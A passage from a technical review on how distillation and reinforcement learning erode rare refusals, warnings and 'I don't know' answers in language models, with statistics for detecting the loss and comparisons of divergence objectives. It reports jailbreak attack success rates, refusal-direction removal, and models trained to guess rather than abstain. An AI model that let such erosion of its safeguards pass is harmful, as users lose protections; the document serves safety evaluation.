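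Song and colleagues could reverse the effect without changing the algorithm or the KL penalty. They replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model admitted ignorance after training, on unanswerable mathematics problems and on unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?":

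| Model | Mathematics, standard training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems, and its average rate rose to about 90 percent when they made up 30 percent of the training data. The larger models also applied what they had learned from mathematics to factual questions. This is strong evidence that the prompts and the reward determined whether the behavior survived, since the method was otherwise the same.

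The fix also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school problems and from 57 to 50 percent on harder competition problems. Some of that loss may come from flawed training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the modified problems and judged about 87 percent to be correct examples of unanswerable questions, so training probably rewarded the models for giving up on some problems they could have solved. An admission of ignorance counted only if it used the exact phrase the prompt asked for, so a model that instead explained what information was missing got no credit.

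In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a broader test. They put questions from 20 datasets to 20 leading models of the time. Some questions had false premises, missing details or outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. However, fine-tuning for reasoning can include supervised training as well as RL, so this average does not isolate the effect of a reward.

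A model may still be able to recognize an unanswerable question after it has stopped abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the latter. This might be why a fairly small number of unanswerable problems restored abstention so quickly in Song and colleagues' experiments. The two larger instruction-tuned models often reached their highest abstention rates within 50 training steps.

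These losses matter for distillation because specialist teachers often go through this kind of RL. If a teacher had learned to guess, a student that copied it perfectly would guess too, whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

There is also good evidence that RL preserves existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much their average accuracy on other tasks fell. The SFT models learned from correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the RL models learned from their own responses with GRPO. For the two larger models, the average drops in percentage points were:

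| Model and training task | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 29.2 | −0.3 |

(A negative drop is an improvement.) RL gained more than SFT on the training task in three of the six cases, including both arithmetic runs, so it did not preserve these abilities by learning less.

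Two of the five tests behind each average in this study, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety. Chen and colleagues included them because fine-tuning often erodes safety. But they report only the average, so gains on the other tests could have offset a loss of refusals. For Llama trained on arithmetic, both safety scores could have fallen by 5 points if the other three scores had risen by about 4 points each. Such an offset seems unlikely in all six cases, and the results are at least encouraging for refusals the models already gave reliably.

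Chen and colleagues attribute the lower forgetting under RL to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, learned less but showed about as little forgetting. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data.

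In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They proposed that the further a model moves from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL(starting model‖model), the more it forgets on other tasks. This distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in language models. They also built training labels that solved the image task while moving the model as little as possible. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT does not have to cause more.

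The rule is less reliable in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the same KL and forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, SFT on another model's responses produced a larger KL than SFT on its own responses (48 against 39) but less forgetting (28.9 against 34.6 points).

Shenfeld and colleagues tested common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, but not refusals. Their theory shows why staying close to the starting model might not preserve refusals. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when the reward is either 0 or 1, RL converges to the model closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the starting model with every unrewarded response removed and the probabilities of the rest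 scaled up. A refusal that earns 0 therefore disappears, even though no model with a perfect score is closer to the starting model.

### Why a mode-seeking update can spare old behavior

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimizes the forward KL, which is mode-covering, so it may seem odd that a mode-seeking method would forget less than SFT. Chen and colleagues investigated this with another version of the Gaussian picture, in which the desired distribution has an old peak for what the model can already do and a new peak for the task it should learn.

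A model with only one peak has to move it away from the old task to learn the new one, and here reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. By the time the model had learned the new task to a set level, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. But a model that starts with two peaks can move one to the new task and keep the other where it is. Reverse KL did this, leaving the old peak largely intact, while forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12.

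The reason is where the samples came from. Under reverse KL, the model kept producing samples from its old peak, which already matched the desired distribution closely and so led to little correction. The forward KL samples came only from the new peak, as they would in fine-tuning on a new task, so updates moved probability there from the old one. The simulation therefore changed both the divergence and the source of the data. Forward KL would have penalized losing the old peak if its samples had covered both.

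This account has limits, since training with reverse KL also caused forgetting when Chen and colleagues placed the new peak further away. It also fits some refusals better than others. A model's firm refusals of harmful requests resemble an old peak that training on mathematics need not disturb. But when a model refuses a training prompt in only a minority of its responses, those refusals survive only if the target distribution keeps them, and a reward that favors compliance creates a target that does not keep them.

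### Forgetting in on-policy distillation

The advantage of RL may not carry over to distillation, because a teacher specifies much more than a reward does. A reward for correct answers leaves a model free to keep its own style, but a teacher also pulls the student toward the teacher's wording and habits. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this argument for self-distillation. It proves that, at the same success rate, the teacher's target distribution is at least as far from the starting model as one that only shifts probability between successes and failures. If forgetting grows with that distance, as the paper assumes, distillation should cause more forgetting.

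The best-controlled experiment is in Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar's *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026). They distilled specialist teachers into small students, mainly from Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B, on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They separately varied the source of the training text, the KL direction and the learning rate (the size of each update), with three random seeds per setting. Average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points when the rate was five times as high. The source of the text made much less difference. In a finer comparison of learning rates on arithmetic, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own.

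These results need not contradict those of Chen and colleagues. In their experiments, models trained with SFT at a low learning rate also forgot less, but they did not learn the new task well. Forward KL distillation reached full accuracy at the low rate, perhaps because the teacher's complete probabilities carry more information than written responses. A developer who distills can therefore avoid much of the forgetting by making smaller updates, even without on-policy data.

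The seven tests cover truthfulness, social bias and the recognition of toxic language, but not whether a student refuses harmful requests. The students were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Another comparison does favor reverse KL. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training agents in which the teacher sometimes intervenes. When the researchers replaced its reverse KL with forward KL, students of both sizes scored below their starting point on instruction following and open-ended chat. Neither test measures refusals, but the result is consistent with the lower attack success rates that Budathoki and colleagues mostly found with reverse KL on ordinary data.

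Piskorz and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a mode-seeking update left old behavior in place. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and counted how often the student later answered in Spanish. The student switched almost completely in every setting except on-policy training with reverse KL, where it mostly kept to English. They suggest that when the student begins in English, the teacher still assigns reasonable probability to English continuations, so the student can match the teacher fairly well without ever producing Spanish.

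If safety behaviors work the same way, on-policy reverse KL would tend to preserve the student's existing behaviors, good or bad. A student that already warned users about drug interactions might keep doing so even if its teacher rarely did. But if the student never gave such warnings, it might not learn them from a teacher that did.

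## Whether the loss would be noticed

A student model loses a behavior silently if the behavior becomes so rare that users are affected, while the results of every check the developer runs stay in their normal range. The fourth premise is that this happens when the developer checks only the training loss and routine benchmarks. Better checks may clearly show the decline in the behavior.

### Why the training loss barely moves

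Suppose the teacher refuses a borderline request 5 percent of the time and the student never does. Under reverse KL the penalty is 0.051, all of it at the first token. If responses average 300 tokens and 1 percent of training prompts are of this kind, dropping the refusals raises the average loss per token by

0.051 × 0.01 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.0000017

Under forward KL, a student that refused once in a million times would add about 0.000016 to the training loss. Both figures are too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training batches. Even a student that refused 1 percent of the time where its teacher refused 99 percent would add only 0.00015 if the two models agreed on the rest of each response. The premise is right about the training loss, but the problem comes from averaging and affects forward KL too. A developer could avoid it by logging the divergence separately for the first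 tokens of responses to borderline prompts, where the same drop in refusals would appear as 0.051.

Usefulness scores can rise while safety falls. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled three students on Dolly with chat templates, all three complied with harmful requests more often, but their instruction-following scores rose by 6 to 9 points. Those scores measure word overlap with reference answers to ordinary questions, so failing to refuse harmful requests could not lower them. Raising the share of chat-formatted training examples from half to all changed Gemma's usefulness score by only 0.6 points, while its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 12 points.

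### How many outputs a test needs

A student that never refuses in n outputs may still refuse occasionally. The highest refusal rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is the rate π at which n independent outputs would all lack a refusal 5 percent of the time:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that never appears in a small medical trial. The same limit applies to unsafe answers from a model. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests could still have an attack success rate of up to 1.5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

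Comparing two models usually takes more outputs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates t and s, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [t(1 − t) + s(1 − s)] / (t − s)²

| Teacher's refusal rate | Student's refusal rate | Outputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
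| 1% | 0.1% | 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

These figures assume independent outputs. Repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other, so a test with few prompts is less precise than one with the same number of independent outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference between two models question by question, which removes some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

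If a test takes one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding, adding more prompts does not help detect the loss. A refusal whose opening has 5 percent probability never appears in such a test, whether or not the student has kept it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a model's greedy answers can be safe on many requests for which sampling sometimes produces harmful ones. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 percent of them, but at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one response for about 63 percent of requests, even if every response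 were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo, with the same judge, suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the Llama result.

A handful of samples is also too few to reliably detect a rare refusal. Larsen recommends ten responses per prompt when pooling across temperatures, which is enough to identify a model's usual decision. But if a model refuses a prompt 5 percent of the time, there is about a 60 percent chance that ten responses will include no refusals.

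### Comparing teacher and student on the same prompts

A better test would measure how much of the teacher's behavior the student retains:

1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the teacher, at the deployment temperature and without cutting off unlikely tokens. Group the prompts by how often the teacher refuses.
2. Sample a second set from the teacher, and sample from the student before and after distillation.
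3. Within each group, divide the student's refusal rate by the teacher's rate in the second set. The result is the student's retention.

The second set of teacher responses prevents a false alarm. Suppose the teacher refuses every prompt in a collection 1 percent of the time, and the developer samples 20 responses to each. About 18 percent of the prompts will get at least one refusal, and the teacher's refusal rate on those prompts will appear to average 5.5 percent. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would still refuse them only 1 percent of the time, so it would appear to have lost about four-fifths of its refusals.

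Grouping the prompts also helps identify the cause. Mode-seeking should reduce refusals where they are the teacher's minority answer and increase them where they are its usual answer, whereas general damage to safety training should reduce refusals in both cases. If the teacher refused 500 harmful prompts 99 percent of the time and 500 borderline prompts 5 percent of the time, a student that always gave the teacher's usual answer would refuse all of the harmful prompts and none of the borderline ones. ASR on the harmful prompts would improve from 1 percent to zero, and the overall refusal rate would fall only from 52 to 50 percent.

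To attribute a loss to reverse KL, the developer would also need a student trained with forward KL on the same data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses another control that would be useful here. It compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference.

The test should include several wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and some of the rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability went from 0.02 to 45 percent.

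Developers with access to token probabilities can reduce the sampling by using

P(refusal) = Σ P(opening) × P(refusal | opening)

Forcing the teacher to start 100 responses with "I" shows how often that opening leads to a refusal. If the teacher starts with "I" 1 percent of the time, collecting 100 such responses by ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 outputs. The list of openings to test should come from both models, since the student may have learned to refuse in different words. The token search that Li and colleagues used in SafeSteer can supply candidates, such as "Unfortunately".

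The test also needs harmless prompts, to detect over-refusal. Li and colleagues report in an appendix that they gave their models 805 harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 11 of them (1.37 percent) before training and 22 (2.73 percent) after. They conclude that the student does not over-refuse, which is fair if they mean only that there was no large increase. Reliably detecting a doubling from 1.37 percent would take about 1,700 independent outputs per model.

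### Errors in counting refusals

Those percentages come from a keyword search that counts any response containing phrases such as "illegal" or "not recommended" as a refusal, though helpful answers can contain them too. A keyword search can also miss refusals in unexpected wording, like those of Mansurov and colleagues' student models. If distillation changes how a student model words its refusals, a keyword count could show a loss that didn't happen.

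Model judges handle varied wording better, but their errors matter most when the behavior is rare. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on confirming that a parasitic disease has become rare, gives the standard formula:

expected share of positive results = a + (b − a) × true rate

Suppose a judge detects 95 percent of refusals and mislabels 1 percent of other responses as refusals. A teacher that refused 1 percent of the time would have a measured refusal rate of 1.94 percent, and a student that never refused would have a measured rate of 1 percent, so a complete loss would look like a fall of about half. A developer can correct for the judge's errors to calculate the true rate, but only after checking those errors by hand on each model, because the judge may make more or fewer errors on the student's style than on the teacher's.

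Real judges disagree more than this example assumes. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1 percent of responses. Broken output also causes errors. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a distilled LLaMA model, its attack success rate fell from 35 to 20 percent, but the model had not become safer. Nine of its 40 responses were repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted them as non-compliant.

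Some measurement errors come from how refusal is defined. In Li and colleagues' test of harmless prompts, the judge is instructed to count an answer with caveats or disclaimers as a non-refusal if it contains the requested substance. This is sensible for measuring over-refusal, but a student model that dropped every warning would score the same as one that kept them all.

### Estimating very rare outputs

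Ordinary sampling is adequate for measuring a 5 percent refusal rate, but a developer needs far more samples to tell whether a student now refuses once in a thousand times or once in a million. The difference matters because reverse KL corrects the student far more weakly if it refuses only once in a million times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test one set of prompts for rare failures to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior. They measure p for each tested prompt, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line.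 Extending the line gives the forecast for the larger set.

Tests of the forecasting method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The method also relies on future prompts resembling the test prompts. It could show whether distillation had raised a student's worst-case compliance, but it does not measure how many minority refusals survive.

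Angell and colleagues' method estimates the probability for a single prompt, which is closer to what a retention test needs. They sample from a copy of the model steered toward the rare behavior, then give each response x a weight to correct for the steering:

estimated rate = average of [P(x under the original model) ÷ P(x under the steered copy)] × [1 if x shows the behavior, otherwise 0]

Steering matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The experiments covered harmful answers, flattery and hallucination in single-turn conversations. A developer could steer toward refusal instead, but would need access to the model's internal activations.

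Later methods differ mainly in how they reach the rare outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause partway through generation, duplicate the unfinished responses that seem most likely to lead to the behavior, and drop some of the others, adjusting each response's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. With 1,024 samples, their estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request differed from a brute-force reference by 14 to 26 percent, compared with 31 to 129 percent for Angell and colleagues' method. The samples also remain usable if the definition of the behavior changes, so a developer could count refusals first and warnings later.

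*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event and then reweights the copy's outputs. For probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, and the models were small. With 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of about 16. At that precision, the method could distinguish a rare refusal from one that has practically disappeared, but not a 5 percent rate from a 2.5 percent rate.

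### What ordinary refusal benchmarks catch

The fourth premise is largely wrong for plainly harmful requests, because developers already run refusal benchmarks. Budathoki and colleagues used standard benchmarks and found large losses, including a 35-point rise in a Gemma student's ASR on SORRY-Bench. A benchmark with 440 requests and one answer to each has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 5 to 10 percent. Smaller changes are easy to miss. According to *evalci* (2026), a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions. The choice of benchmark also matters, since the same Gemma student's ASR rose by only 4 points on AdvBench.

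Borderline requests are harder to cover. Standard benchmarks do contain some of them, since Larsen's prompts came from two such benchmarks and included many copyright requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. But a score that averages one answer per prompt can't show whether a student has lost the refusals that used to appear in a minority of samples.

A developer would miss a drop in mid-answer warnings for a different reason, which is that refusal benchmarks don't count them. If warnings were counted, a small sample could reveal the drop. For example, if a teacher warned in 64 percent of its answers and its student in 32 percent, about 35 answers from each would usually be enough.

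Fallbacks in long agent tasks take a lot of compute to test. Suppose one task in 50 reaches a point where the agent should ask before deleting files, and the teacher asks 90 percent of the time while the student asks 70 percent. Detecting that drop takes about 60 such occasions per model, or roughly 3,000 complete tasks. Starting each run from a saved state just before the deletion would reduce this to about 60 short runs, but the developer would have to know in advance which situations to save.

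## Objectives designed to keep low-probability behavior

If tests show that a student has lost an occasional refusal, the developer can change the divergence, or keep it and change the prompts, the teacher or the weight on particular tokens. Researchers have proposed several new divergences since 2025, mostly to improve accuracy and variety in mathematics and general instruction following, so we have to infer their effect on refusals from the formulas.

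### Four versions of α on one scale

Four recent methods have a setting called α. ABKD, *AMiD* and α-DPG (Kruszewski and colleagues) normally keep it fixed during training, while *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes it from token to token. The table converts each method's α to the scale used so far, where 0 is reverse KL and 1 is forward KL.

| Method | α in the paper | α on the scale used here |
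|---|---|---|
| ABKD | Paired with a second setting, β | α ÷ (α + β), exact only if α + β = 1 |
| α-DPG | 0 is forward KL, 1 is reverse KL | 1 − α |
| O²PD | −1 is reverse KL, 1 is forward KL | (1 + α) ÷ 2 |
| AMiD | Shape of the teacher–student mixture | No equivalent |

ABKD's divergence, in the form that *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* gives, is

D = Σ [λPˢ + (1−λ)Qˢ − P^(sλ) · Q^(s(1−λ))] / [s²λ(1−λ)]

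where P is the teacher, Q is the student, s = α + β and λ = α/s. Later papers usually test it with α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, so λ is 0.22, fairly close to reverse KL. But s is 0.9 instead of 1, and raising a small probability to the power 0.9 makes it larger, which gives rare tokens extra weight. If a teacher refuses 1 percent of the time and its student never does, the penalty is 0.025 with these settings, compared with 0.010 under reverse KL. It is still bounded.

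ABKD's gain in general quality over reverse KL is small and inconsistent. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* compared the two on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers. ABKD beat reverse KL for one pair of models (21.68 against 21.07) and scored slightly lower for the other two pairs. These tests did not measure refusals.

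### Mixing the teacher into the student

AMiD replaces the student's distribution in the loss with a mixture r of the two models:

r ∝ [0.1 · Pᵏ + 0.9 · Qᵏ]^(1/k), where k = (1 − α)/2

At α = −1 the mixture is an ordinary weighted average, and as α approaches 1 it becomes a geometric mean. The method works with any divergence. *AMiD* reports the following average ROUGE-L scores for a small GPT-2 student trained with forward KL from the teacher to the mixture. The last column shows the penalty we calculated for when the teacher refuses 1 percent of the time and the student never does.

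| α in AMiD | Average score | Penalty for dropping the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No mixture | 17.61 | No limit |
| 1 | 18.16 | No limit |
| 0 | 18.76 | 0.036 |
| −1 | 20.80 | 0.014 |
| −3 | 22.49 | 0.0047 |
| −5 | 22.66 | 0.0024 |

When α is below 1, the mixture always contains some of the teacher's refusal, even if the student has none, so the penalty for losing it is limited. The best-scoring setting has the lowest penalty, about a quarter of the 0.010 under plain reverse KL. This agrees with the paper's finding that lower values of α make the student more mode-seeking. A developer who chose this version because its loss is nominally a forward KL would get less protection for a minority refusal than from reverse KL. The paper's main tests cover instruction following, translation, summarization and mathematics, but not safety.

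### Accuracy against variety in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues give the clearest measurements of what α does. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Their training target was the model's own distribution with all incorrect proofs removed. They trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. On the scale used here, the results were:

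| α | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts | Entropy of proof commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| 0.75 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 |
| 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

Lowering the value from 0.75 to 0.001 raised the success rate per attempt by almost 10 points, but the model failed every attempt on 14 more of the 200 problems. Most of the change came at values of 0.1 and below. Choosing 0.5 as a compromise would have given nearly the same result as forward KL.

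Forward KL in this experiment also lacked some of its usual protection for rare answers. The model learns from its own samples, and each sampled answer gets a reward, which at α = 1 is

target probability ÷ model's probability − 1

Training was unstable at α of about 0.5 and above when this reward had no limit, so the researchers capped it at 10. Suppose the target gives a refusal 1 percent probability and the model gives it 0.001 percent. Without the cap, the reward would be 999, which would make up for how rarely the model produces the refusal. With the cap, the average push toward refusing is about a hundredth as strong, and it shrinks further as the model refuses less often, much as it does under reverse KL.

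The experiment tested only theorem proving, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. In an ethics statement, Kruszewski and colleagues warn that preserving variety makes a model adhere less strictly to the checker. They consider this harmless for proofs but potentially more concerning when developers use such methods to make a model follow a policy.

### Choosing α for each token

O²PD sets α by comparing the teacher's 16 most probable tokens with the student's. Within each batch, positions where the two lists overlap least get forward KL, positions where they overlap most get reverse KL, and the rest get something in between. The loss also groups all the tokens it doesn't compare individually into one category. Training covers only the first 20 percent of each response, because Zu and colleagues found that a teacher becomes less accurate the more student-written text it continues.

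The method raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks by 1.89, 4.81 and 5.29 points over ordinary on-policy distillation for three pairs of models. In tests that removed one component at a time, switching abruptly between the two KLs did worse than changing α gradually. The researchers did not test safety.

The overlap rule could easily miss a lost refusal. Suppose the teacher's list includes the opening of a refusal at 2 percent probability, and the student's list matches it except for that opening, so 15 of 16 tokens overlap, or 94 percent. In one of the experiments, average overlap rose from about 61 to 70 percent during training, so the rule would treat this position as well matched and apply something close to reverse KL. At positions with above-median overlap, the loss also compares individually only the tokens on both lists. It would pool the missing opening with thousands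 of other tokens, and the student could match the pool's total probability without ever refusing.

Restricting training to the start of a response suits refusals, which mostly begin there, but it does not directly train the model to give warnings near the end of an answer.

### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL at some positions:

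loss = reverse KL + [1 if teacher entropy > 0.8, otherwise 0] × forward KL

A comparison of an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student on competition mathematics motivated the extra term. After ordinary on-policy distillation, 6.8 percent of the student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5 percent of the teacher's. Adding the term brought the student's entropy distribution much closer to the teacher's.

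Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The share of problems they solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 points. Some of these gains come from very few problems. On one 30-problem test, a 10-point gain for the largest student amounts to three problems.

The researchers also tried rewarding the student for having high entropy. The student's entropy stayed about as high as with their own method, but it matched the teacher less closely at positions where the teacher was uncertain. A student can therefore keep its overall variety while losing the alternatives its teacher would give. Other tests covered science questions, general knowledge and open-ended instructions, but not refusals.

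### A 2 percent refusal can leave the entropy low

An entropy trigger detects positions where the teacher has many plausible options, which need not be the positions where it sometimes refuses. Suppose the teacher begins with "I" to refuse 2 percent of the time and with "To" the other 98 percent:

entropy = −0.02 × ln 0.02 − 0.98 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.098

This is about an eighth of the 0.8 threshold. Other cases show what the trigger responds to:

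| Teacher's opening tokens | Entropy | Forward KL added? |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant opening at 98%, refusal at 2% | 0.098 | No |
| Two compliant openings at 90% and 8%, refusal at 2% | 0.38 | No |
| One compliant opening at 50%, refusal at 50% | 0.69 | No |
| Three equally likely compliant openings, no refusal | 1.10 | Yes |
| Three equally likely compliant openings, refusal at 2% | 1.17 | Yes |

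The trigger for forward KL never fires when the teacher has only two possible openings, even if the teacher refuses half the time. If there are three equally likely compliant openings, it fires whether or not the teacher ever refuses. So whether forward KL is applied to a minority refusal depends mainly on how many ways the teacher can start a helpful answer.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters a lot if the student has almost lost the refusal. When the student refuses once in a million times and the teacher 2 percent of the time, forward KL corrects the refusal's logit by about 0.02 and reverse KL by about 0.00001. Lowering the threshold below 0.098 would catch this case but also add forward KL wherever the teacher was even slightly uncertain. A better rule might add forward KL when the teacher gives a token at least 1 percent probability and the student gives it less than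 a tenth as much. None of the methods described here uses such a rule.

### Correcting the balance among rare tokens

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* takes a different approach, which applies at every position. Reverse KL splits exactly into two parts. One compares the total probability of the target token with that of all the others, and the other compares the two models' distributions over those other tokens. Ordinary reverse KL multiplies the latter by the student's total probability for the other tokens, so a student can reduce it just by becoming more confident in the target. The new loss replaces that multiplier with a constant:

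loss = KL(target or not, student‖teacher) + 0.5 × KL(other tokens, student‖teacher)

Suppose the teacher gives the target 98 percent probability, a refusal 1 percent and other openings 1 percent. If the student moves the refusal's 1 percent to the other openings, the penalty is 0.014 under reverse KL and 0.35 under the new loss, 25 times as high. But if the student drops all the alternatives and gives the target nearly 100 percent, only the new loss's first term may apply, and its penalty is about 0.02, the same as under reverse KL. The method therefore mainly prevents other rare tokens from replacing a refusal.

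It also helps only modestly once the refusal's probability is close to zero. If the student gives the refusal a probability of one in a million and gives the rest of the 2 percent to the other openings, the correction is 27 times as strong as under reverse KL but only about 2.5 percent as strong as under forward KL.

The new loss had the highest average ROUGE-L for all three pairs of models tested, beating reverse KL by 0.42, 0.43 and 2.04 points. Variety increased slightly, with the share of distinct word pairs rising from 0.601 to 0.622, still well below the share under forward KL. Increasing the weight on the other tokens but keeping the original multiplier did not produce the same gains in quality, so removing the multiplier seems to matter. None of the paper's benchmarks test safety.

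### What wider coverage costs

Forward KL preserves rare answers but usually lowers quality. In the same experiments, a Llama student with 1 billion parameters scored 22.90 with forward KL, 26.71 with reverse KL, and 25.89 with an equally weighted sum of the two. For the other two pairs, the sum came within 0.1 points of reverse KL but never beat it. This drop in score is fairly small, given that the sum corrects a nearly lost refusal about half as strongly as forward KL does and reverse KL alone barely corrects it.

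Applying forward KL more selectively can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports 67.8 percent accuracy on MATH500 with reverse KL alone. Adding forward KL at every position gave 67.6 percent, while adding it only at positions chosen by the entropy trigger gave 68.7 percent.

For safety, the greater danger is that a student trained to cover everything will also do things that its teacher never does. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with a target that splits evenly between two valid answers and never gives a third. They compare two possible students:

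| | Valid answer A | Valid answer B | Invalid answer | Forward KL | Divergence at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out student | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated student | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

If the valid answers are two ways of refusing and the invalid one is a nerve agent recipe, forward KL gives a lower loss to the student that produces the recipe 34 percent of the time. At α = 0.5, the other student has the lower loss. This example compares only two students, and one with enough capacity would match the target under either divergence. But it shows why a developer should not switch to forward KL on all prompts just to keep a few borderline refusals.

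By the earlier formulas, raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the penalty for a small omission about nine times as high, but it cuts the penalty for doing something the teacher never does to about a ninth.

### Changing the prompts or the teacher instead

Adding borderline prompts is often more effective than changing the divergence, provided the student still refuses sometimes. If the teacher refuses 2 percent of the time and the student 1 percent, the correction is 0.0070 under reverse KL and 0.010 under forward KL. Switching to forward KL therefore strengthens the correction by less than half, while using ten times as many borderline prompts strengthens it tenfold. But if the student refuses only once in a million times, reverse KL needs about 2,000 times as many prompts to match forward KL. Refusals are therefore much easier to preserve during distillation than to restore afterward.

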